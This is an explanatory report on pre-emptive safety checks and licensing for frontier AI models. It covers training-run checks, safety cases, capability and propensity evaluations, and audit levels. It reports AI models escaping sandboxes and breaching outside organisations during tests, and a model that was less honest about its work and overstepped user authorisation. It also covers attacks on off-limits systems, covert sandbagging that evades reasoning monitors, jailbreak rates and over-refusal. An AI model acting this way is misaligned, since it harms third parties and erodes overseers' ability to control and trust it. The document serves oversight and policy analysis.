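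Nuclear licensing did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but the reactor design the NRC had approved limited the damage. A valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Part of the core melted, but the containment building, which was designed for serious accidents, kept most of the radioactive material inside.

It is harder to tell how many dangerous plants licensing has stopped. An older NRC brochure lists 126 operating licences and about 100 other plants that began the licensing process but did not complete it. Companies dropped out for various reasons, so the NRC would not necessarily have considered these plants unsafe.

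### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that help approval regulation work for medicines. The table compares these conditions with what they found in frontier AI in 2024.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | The regulator approves a particular molecule | Developers and users can modify a model after approval |
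| Known companies | Drug makers are few enough to supervise | The main developers are known, but cheaper methods could bring in many more |
| Tests for known risks | Researchers have measured common side effects for decades | There are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Companies register drugs with the FDA before human trials | Developers share limited information and may not document all their tests |
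| Visible development and use | Insurers and doctors make secret sales difficult | Large training runs use a noticeable amount of computing power, but small or foreign projects may escape attention |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, hospitals and courts help control how people use drugs | Similar institutions are still at an early stage |

The lack of agreed endpoints is probably the hardest problem. An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures, such as death or tumour growth. Researchers know many drugs can damage the liver, so they can give a drug to thousands of patients and estimate how often it does. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases. Testers can invent dangerous scenarios, but they may miss the important one. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators' stress tests did not include a severe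 enough fall in house prices.

Drug regulators often accept surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. A trial of a diabetes drug might measure blood sugar instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. An AI evaluation is a kind of surrogate too, since testers might measure a model's knowledge of pathogens to judge whether it could help someone cause an epidemic. Medical researchers can follow patients for years to find out whether a surrogate predicts illness or death, but AI researchers have no record of catastrophes against which to check their evaluations.

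A molecule is also more stable than an AI model. Evidence from one group of patients applies to others because they all take the same drug. A developer can change a model's behaviour through further training, and a customer can give it new abilities by connecting it to other software. The regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval. Reviews would never end if every change required one, but a regulator that exempted small changes might miss some that are dangerous in combination.

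Medicines also have a clear moment of sale, and few people outside the trials are exposed to them before then. An AI model could cause harm before its release if thieves copied its weights. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or even for the data centres where they train and store their models.

They conclude that the greatest obstacles are enforcement and, perhaps most importantly, the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. The second obstacle applies most directly to regulation based on drug trials. The NRC can license a reactor without a large sample of meltdowns, because engineers can analyse accidents that have never happened. But they understand the physics of a reactor far better than AI researchers understand how a model will behave. Copying nuclear licensing would reduce the need for accident statistics, but it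 would require a theory of AI behaviour that researchers do not yet have.

Carpenter and Ezell think these obstacles may be temporary. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Approval before sale came in the 1930s, after scientific advances and a series of crises. AI regulators could likewise begin with reporting requirements and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this gradual approach is risky if the first major accident is irreversible.

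### What carries over to AI

Drug and aircraft regulators keep monitoring products after approving them. The FDA collects reports of side effects, changes warning labels and can remove drugs from the market. It can therefore correct a mistaken approval, but only if someone looks for evidence of harm and acts on it.

Monitoring after approval often falls short. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised to carry out 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. Companies have a strong incentive to finish a trial when they need it to sell a drug, but a much weaker one once the drug is on sale. An AI regulator could maintain the incentive by granting approvals that expire unless the developer provides evidence from real use.

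Regulators also have to act quickly on what they learn. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered changes to the instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded them three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had taken similar action. A regulator could withdraw an AI model from use in the same way only if the developer had not published its weights.

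Good supervision takes a large and skilled staff. According to Carpenter and Ezell, US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Supervising the few frontier AI developers would take far fewer people, but those people would have to understand a technology that changes quickly. If a regulator relied on developers' employees for some of the checking, it would need enough experts of its own to notice when a supposedly minor update had made a model much more dangerous.

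## At what point in a model's life must the check come?

Unlike most medicines, an AI model can cause harm before its release, even during training. The table shows five points at which an authority could check a frontier model. At each later point, testers have more to examine, but refusing approval prevents fewer kinds of harm.

| Point | Evidence available | Harm a refusal can still prevent | What a refusal costs |
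|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training run | Planned compute, forecasts, and plans for security, testing and stopping | All harm from the model | The model's benefits, but little of the money for training |
| At intervals during the run | Tests of unfinished versions | Harm from further training and from later use | Idle chips and delay, or the whole investment if the run never resumes |
| Before internal deployment | Tests of the trained model and records of its training | Harm from use by the developer's staff, and from release | The model's help with the developer's own work |
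| Before release as a service | All of the above, plus experience of internal use | Harm from customers' use | Sales, and the benefits to customers |
| Before release of the weights | All of the above, plus experience of the service, if there was one | Misuse of copies that nobody can recall | The benefits of letting others run and modify the model |

The right time for the check depends on how the harm would happen. If the worry is that customers will use a model to make a weapon, a check before release is early enough, as long as nobody steals the weights first. If the model might attack other computers by itself, the check has to come before anyone gives it tools that could reach them. Models often get such tools during training.

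### Before a training run

Before training there is no model to test, so the authority has to examine the developer's forecasts and plans.

Developers can use smaller models to forecast a larger model's general performance after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a model's prediction error falls reliably as developers add data and computation. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation removes 10% of the remaining error that training can remove. A developer that has seen this pattern in runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP can predict that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP will leave about 81% of the removable error left at 10²⁴ FLOP.

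This forecast is of little use for predicting particular dangers. A model that predicts text better will probably be better at many things, but nobody can calculate from the error whether it could break into a company's network. Caputo notes that models sometimes show abilities nobody predicted. A forecast can therefore justify stronger precautions, but it is weak evidence for banning a training run outright.

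The precautions are easier to examine. Inspectors can ask who will have access to the weights, what the model will be able to reach during training, when testers will examine it, and which results would stop the run. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a similar practice, in which companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each one, and prepare to pause if those safeguards are not in place.

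Inspectors can test containment before a new model exists. Developers usually run risky models in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training systems and reach the internet. An authority could require a similar test before every large training run. But a more capable model may escape a sandbox that held its predecessors, so someone has to repeat the test as training proceeds.

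Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments introduce checks on training gradually:

1. Companies notify the government before a frontier training run.
2. As models become more capable, companies also have to submit a risk assessment. This could be a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, covering the expected capabilities and risks, information security, and plans for testing. Independent assessors could review it.
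3. Eventually, companies need the regulator's approval. If the regulator is not satisfied that the risks are low enough, the run does not go ahead.

Belfield compares the last step to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He suggests that governments enforce the rules by letting only compliant companies accumulate the advanced chips that such runs need. He also expects security requirements to tighten. In 2024, he wrote that no company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing its model weights.

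Belfield thinks the burden would be small, because only a few companies do frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year, and all of them already assess risks when they plan. That is a fair estimate of the paperwork, at least for pretraining. It would be too low if every later round of training on the same model also needed approval, and it doesn't include what a company would lose if approval were refused.

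A refusal before training wastes less money than a later one, since the developer has not yet used the computing time and can use its chips for something else. Developers can evidently reschedule large runs. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided to delay pretraining new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. A delay an authority imposed at short notice would probably cost more than a planned one.

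### During the run

Developers save copies of an unfinished model, called checkpoints, which testers can examine while training continues. Even if an unfinished model has dangerous knowledge, it may do badly on a test because it has not yet learned to follow instructions. OpenAI's first safety framework dealt with this by giving the model extra training in the dangerous skill before testing it, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

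The same framework called for tests at least every time "effective" training compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, doubled. Short intervals matter because abilities can appear quickly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which models, over a fivefold increase in compute, fully acquired the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Testing at every doubling would produce at least two tests during such an increase, while testing at every quadrupling might produce only one.

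Even so, testing at each doubling leaves a long gap before the final test. If a run lasts 100 days at a constant speed and the final test is on day 100, the previous one is on day 50, so nobody has to test the model in between, when it is most capable. An authority could close the gap by also requiring tests at fixed times.

Doublings of training compute are an even worse trigger for checks during reinforcement learning (RL), which usually follows pretraining. In RL, a model attempts tasks such as fixing software, and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry estimates that all the training after pretraining used 10–20% of a model's training compute. At 20%, the total would be only 1.25 times the pretraining compute, so the entire RL stage could finish without triggering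 a check. The share has probably grown since then, but a rule for RL still needs another trigger, such as a number of days or access to a new tool.

RL also needs closer supervision than pretraining, because models often run code and use other software while they learn. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had considered frontier RL runs and internal deployments its highest-risk work, since both can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools and networks.

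A developer loses less from a pause during training than from a permanent refusal. It can keep the latest checkpoint and continue from it later, so a pause takes away time and the use of some chips. If the authority never lets the run resume, the developer may lose everything it has spent on the model.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The breach reached the systems that serve Hugging Face's customers, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

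These breaches happened during testing, which a pre-emptive check requires. An authority that demands tests of a model's ability to attack computers also has to make sure, before the tests begin, that they are contained.

OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models in research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach and early evidence that its coming model Astra might have "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its safety framework.

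Before the breach, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and every use of a model with tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that gave tools to its more capable models. Automatic detectors examined the model's internal activity and passed suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, a model could keep running for an hour after the activity was detected.

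The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as running the monitored models. OpenAI also says that its new security measures caused great cost and delay to its research. Few such figures or admissions are available on the burden of checks during training, and these come from the company itself.

In a further incident on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. It gained limited access to the internet and used it to query a public chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Querying a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into a company, but the model got out a month after OpenAI had announced stronger network isolation. Inspectors who approved the August plans on paper could easily have missed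 the same mistake.

By November, OpenAI had concluded that frontier models should be trained without live internet access. It had also built a system that could halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. This shortens the last step of the response, but a person or program must still detect the problem and give the order.

The developers had believed that their models were contained, so a government licence would have helped prevent the breaches only if inspectors had found weaknesses that the developers had missed. The pauses were voluntary, so OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to start again.

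### Safety cases for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI adopted a version of this idea after the September incident. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run.

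The documents would cover the following precautions:

- **Training:** The developer looks for faulty tasks that reward cheating, and penalises models that exploit them. It also tracks whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- **Containment:** The developer secures the sandbox and the systems around it, attacks them repeatedly to find weaknesses, and keeps records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
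- **Monitoring:** The developer watches for misbehaviour while training is under way. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the programs that score a model during training should not see this reasoning, because a model penalised for what it writes might learn to hide its intentions.

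The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review a safety case. In a "dissent report", a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the claims. If a new security flaw later undermines the case, the company must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

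This process is stronger than a single report from the team that wants to continue training. The dissent report gives someone a duty to find mistakes, and one doubtful executive can stop the run. But everyone with a veto is inside the company and may be reluctant to let it fall behind competitors.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practices. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. The guidelines call for thresholds that would block a run if a model too often recognised that it was being tested, but neither news account gives a number. Without agreed thresholds, two executives could reasonably reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

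On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which test AI models or study their internal workings. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo can see checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour, and will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

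The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised. In September he pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators the same access as employees. Even so, evaluators who can examine a model's training may find problems they could not find by questioning the finished model.

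### Before internal deployment

Once training is finished, the developer's staff want to use the model and may let it browse the internet, read internal messages and change the company's software. With that access, a model that behaved well in a sandbox has many more opportunities to cause damage.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. But a developer may not learn which level applies until partway through development. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and only then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

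Internal use can produce valuable evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited period in which some employees used a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, designed new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

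OpenAI takes this as support for deploying models in stages. That seems right for faults that staff can notice and correct, and a trial among employees exposes fewer people than one among customers. But the model had reached employees with faults that the earlier tests could not find. If one of those faults had been an ability to spread to other companies' computers, having few users would have offered little protection.

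Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has started using a model internally, because there are no customers and no announcement. A developer might never release its best model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses a powerful model to make money in financial markets. An authority that checks models only on release would never examine that model.

Refusing internal deployment can also cause a large loss, because developers increasingly use their models for research and programming and may have to work more slowly without them. The loss is hard for a regulator to estimate because it depends on projects that only the developer knows about.

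### Before release

By the time a developer wants to sell access to a model, it can draw on all the earlier tests and on its employees' experience. OpenAI used such evidence in September 2026 when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised.

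OpenAI lost less from this refusal than the full cost of a new model, because it hoped to reuse the underlying model for further reinforcement learning and customers could still use the predecessor, released less than a month earlier. An authority could also make many refusals temporary. Belfield suggests that regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before reconsidering a release.

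Publishing a model's weights calls for a stricter check than offering the model as a service. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, and anyone who downloads it can retrain it to remove its good behaviour. Before the weights are published, testers therefore have to assess what the model could do if someone tried to make it dangerous.

Releasing a model as a service first would give the authority evidence from real use before it decided whether to allow the release of the weights. Researchers and businesses that wanted to run the model privately would have to wait, but everyone else could use the service in the meantime.

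### Why compute thresholds are becoming less useful

Governments have often used compute thresholds to decide which models their rules cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶.

These thresholds work best when models improve mainly through more pretraining, so they fit reasoning models badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at programming and mathematics, but it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

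A model can also improve without further training. Reasoning models generally do better on difficult problems when given more computing power and time for each answer. Suppose testers give a model one minute to plan a cyberattack and it fails, but a customer later lets it work for ten hours. The training compute is the same, but the test result may no longer hold. Testers therefore need to report how much computation the model had during the test, and the authority needs to know how much users could give it. The same problem arises if a customer runs hundreds of small models together.

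Even training compute is awkward to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or work repeated after a run crashes. They also imagine a powerful model designing a successor so efficient that it falls below the threshold. Lawmakers could answer these questions, but governments might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to structure their work around the rules.

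Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. As computation gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above a fixed threshold, even if those models are no longer near the frontier. Regulators would then spend time on less dangerous systems unless they raised the threshold.

Compute remains relevant. Anthropic's plans for new pretraining runs suggest that developers still value them, and such runs are easier to notice than small experiments. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working or algorithms improved greatly. An authority can still use a compute threshold to identify some of the largest projects, but staying below it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

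OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different measure, InfoCom reports. Companies would have to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability, measured mainly by perplexity (how well the model predicts text) together with other evaluations. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, so it could provide a warning before the model is finished. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

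Another option is to require checks only after a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would discourage developers from looking for such abilities.

### Models that keep learning

Most checks rely on people using the same model that testers examined. A model that keeps updating its weights during use moves further from the tested version over time, so it might pass a test in January and acquire a dangerous skill by June.

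Continual learning also makes compute thresholds harder to apply. If all the computation used to run a model counts as training, even a fairly weak but popular model could eventually exceed the threshold, but if none of it counts, a model could change a great deal without ever needing another check. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility of a rule that accounts for how intensively the weights change, but note that the boundary between training and use may be hard to define.

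Regular retesting would reduce the problem. An authority could also require the developer to keep a copy of the approved model and return to it if the updated version failed a retest. This would work for a service, where the developer controls the weights, but not for thousands of downloaded copies that have each learned different things.

### Checking the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base the rules on the company rather than the model. In their example, the rules cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods and is easier for legislators to understand.

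Frontier AI has been compared with banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a previously safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators who examine an AI company as a whole could look at its security, hiring and internal use of models. They could also notice dangers that come from combining models. One model might be good at acting independently but know little about pathogens, while a weaker one has the dangerous knowledge.

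The proposal is mainly about who must follow the rules. It leaves open how strict those rules should be, so a government could use the spending test to choose companies and then require them to get approval before risky training runs. This would bring o1-mini under supervision without anyone counting its FLOP.

The spending test also has gaps. It exempts smaller companies by design, which spares them expense and lets regulators concentrate on the largest developers. But Caputo expects more companies to reach the frontier if pretraining becomes less important. A small company might use RL to turn published weights into a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion. A government could cover this case by letting either high spending or a dangerous test result trigger the check, but it would still have to find the company first.

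Inspecting the company also cannot replace testing its models. OpenAI produced GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor within weeks of each other, but had to test the new model to discover that it was less honest.

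## What does a safety check examine, and how much does a pass prove?

A safety check on a frontier model usually examines what harm the model can do, how it tends to behave, how well the developer's safeguards hold, and how hard it would be to steal the weights. Developers report many of the results in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) covers all four subjects and includes tests by outside organisations.

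### Dangerous capabilities

Capability tests measure how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task, or at a harmless one that needs the same skills. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

OpenAI's security experts tested Astra on a widely used web browser and an operating system. They gave it the source code and a goal, and supervised it for safety without offering hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also found a way to take control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical.

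In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully. In its own tests, OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. An authority that saw only Irregular's results might have placed Astra below the Critical level.

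A model that succeeds at a capability test has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not elicit it. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or more time could reveal more ability. Refusals can also hide an ability. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Experts scored 80%. Testers can avoid this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse.

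### Tendencies

A model that can attack a network may never do so unless someone asks. To test whether it will attack unasked, testers give it a task and an opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and put a copy of the answer on a separate system that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, attacked that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

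The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got a worse result from a similar experiment. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing real was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious action against outside targets. In some cases it created fake identities and tried to slip harmful code into a public software project. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, Astra misbehaved in only 2 of 500 runs.

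On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had found that Astra respects limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be right, because the two organisations tested different situations. Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's exercise was a poor guide to its behaviour in AISI's simulations, although both tests involved hard hacking problems and a tempting target outside the task.

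### Safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run monitors that block harmful answers, and suspend the accounts of users who keep trying. Testers attack these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help it should refuse. OpenAI tested two models on a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks that it had built to work on earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The test left out the monitors that would also run in normal use.

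A safeguard can also be too strict, so testers need to count the harmless requests it blocks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

### Security of the weights

Monitors and account bans are useless if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. OpenAI reports that it encrypts saved copies of Astra, limits who can reach them, restricts outgoing connections and watches for theft. The system card gives no results from an attempt to steal the weights. The closest it comes to a measurement is an exercise in which Astra attacked 22 pieces of software inspired by those in OpenAI's internal systems. Astra broke into 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. OpenAI says further barriers surround this software,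 so the company's security does not depend on it.

Readers therefore know which protections OpenAI has, but not how long they would hold against a skilled thief. Publishing the details could help thieves. An authority could instead hire experts to attempt a mock theft and read their report in private.

### "The model cannot" and "the safeguards prevent it"

A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a certain harm, or that it can but safeguards will stop it. OpenAI uses both arguments for Astra. In biology, the Critical level covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold on all four current tests for this level. In one, it had to predict how well newly discovered bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of various mammals, and its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need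 Critical safeguards in biology. In cybersecurity, where the model had already broken into a browser, OpenAI had to rely on safeguards.

If a model really is unable to do something dangerous, that inability gives better protection, because it still holds if a thief copies the weights or a monitor breaks down. But developers find inability harder to demonstrate as models improve, because tests that once separated safe models from dangerous ones become too easy. OpenAI has retired two older hacking tests for this reason and may retire two of its four tests for the lower, High level in biology. Harder tests need new thresholds, and nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. OpenAI says the thresholds for its three newest biology tests were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

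A capable model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the test does not show that it would underperform by choice. But because sandbagging can go undetected, a low score is good evidence of inability only if there is some other reason to think the model was trying.

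### A small safety case

Suppose OpenAI had to persuade an authority to let it offer Astra as a service. Part of its safety case might concern a criminal who wants to break into hospitals through an unknown flaw in their operating system. The illustration below uses OpenAI's published results.

The case starts with the claim that, over the next three months, an ordinary customer is very unlikely to use the service to build a working attack on an unknown flaw in a hardened, widely used system. This claim is precise enough to be proved wrong because it specifies the customer, the route, the harm and the period. It does not cover vetted security researchers, who would need a separate case because they get a more permissive version of Astra.

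OpenAI must then argue that the criminal could not get past the refusals and monitors for long enough to build such an attack, and could not get Astra's weights. It cannot argue that Astra is unable to build one, because OpenAI's own experts watched it do so. Each step of the argument needs evidence, and each piece of evidence leaves some doubt.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
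| The model refuses | It refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks | A criminal can try again after a refusal |
| The ordinary service rarely writes working attacks | It completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration attacks, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92% | A determined criminal may ask in ways that the test did not include |
| New jailbreaks are hard to find | Four outside teams found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity; OpenAI found some itself and added protections | Someone may find another and keep it secret |
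| OpenAI stops persistent offenders | It reviews suspicious accounts, and can restrict or ban them | Nobody outside knows how many offenders this misses |
| The weights stay secure | OpenAI uses encryption, access controls and monitoring | There are no published results from a mock theft |

The 2.4% and 92% figures show most clearly that this argument depends on the safeguards, because the model is able to do the work.

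The authority then has to judge the steps together. If the model misses 10% of harmful requests and a monitor misses 10%, a criminal gets past both 1% of the time, provided the two fail independently. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the monitor, and the figure could then be close to 10%. For biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from its other safeguards to make shared failures less likely. An authority could test for shared failures by having outsiders attack the whole system at once.

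Finally, the case should list what would invalidate it, such as a jailbreak that produces a working attack, a change to the monitors, or new tools that make Astra more capable.

This case covers only misuse by criminals. OpenAI treats a model that acts without authorisation on its own as a separate route to severe harm. Refusals do little to prevent this, since nobody has made a harmful request. A case covering that route would include AISI's simulated attacks as evidence, and would depend more on the model's tendencies and on monitors that can stop it quickly.

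### Who checks, and with what access

Developers have the best access to their models and the strongest reasons to want them to pass. Kumari reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place inside the companies (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

Outside evaluators usually have less access and little time. Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. For its June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, a version without safeguards, the full written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the review before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential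 information, and METR warned readers not to treat its review as robust formal oversight.

A government institute may still depend on developers for access and time, even though its income doesn't come from them. AISI said limited testing time reduced the depth of its work on Astra. It also couldn't finish testing how well people could monitor the model during long tasks.

Government testers can cause accidents too. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what they could do if misused. Testing under these conditions is more informative but also more dangerous.

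### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues specify the access each of their four assurance levels requires and give rough costs, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The model through an interface, its written reasoning, and selected documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
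| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training records, safety cases, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and major decisions, as they happen | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; tampered chips |
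| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records of all computing and surprise visits to facilities | Completely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at the lowest level might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, the auditor could add that it had repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

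At the highest level, several teams, chosen independently and sharing no tools or suppliers, would have full access to the company. They would make unannounced inspections and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Other specialists would attack the checking system itself, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably have to take part. They suggested the technology might be ready by late 2027 if major investment began soon.

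By these standards, Apollo's three days with Astra were short even for the lowest level. Its four-month agreement with OpenAI is closer to the second level.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, two leading developers promised outsiders much deeper access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic said these "embedded evaluators" would have access comparable to an employee's, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI made a similar commitment.

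Embedding addresses a weakness of short pre-release tests. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would not know whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR believes a traditional pre-release test cannot settle that question, because answering it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

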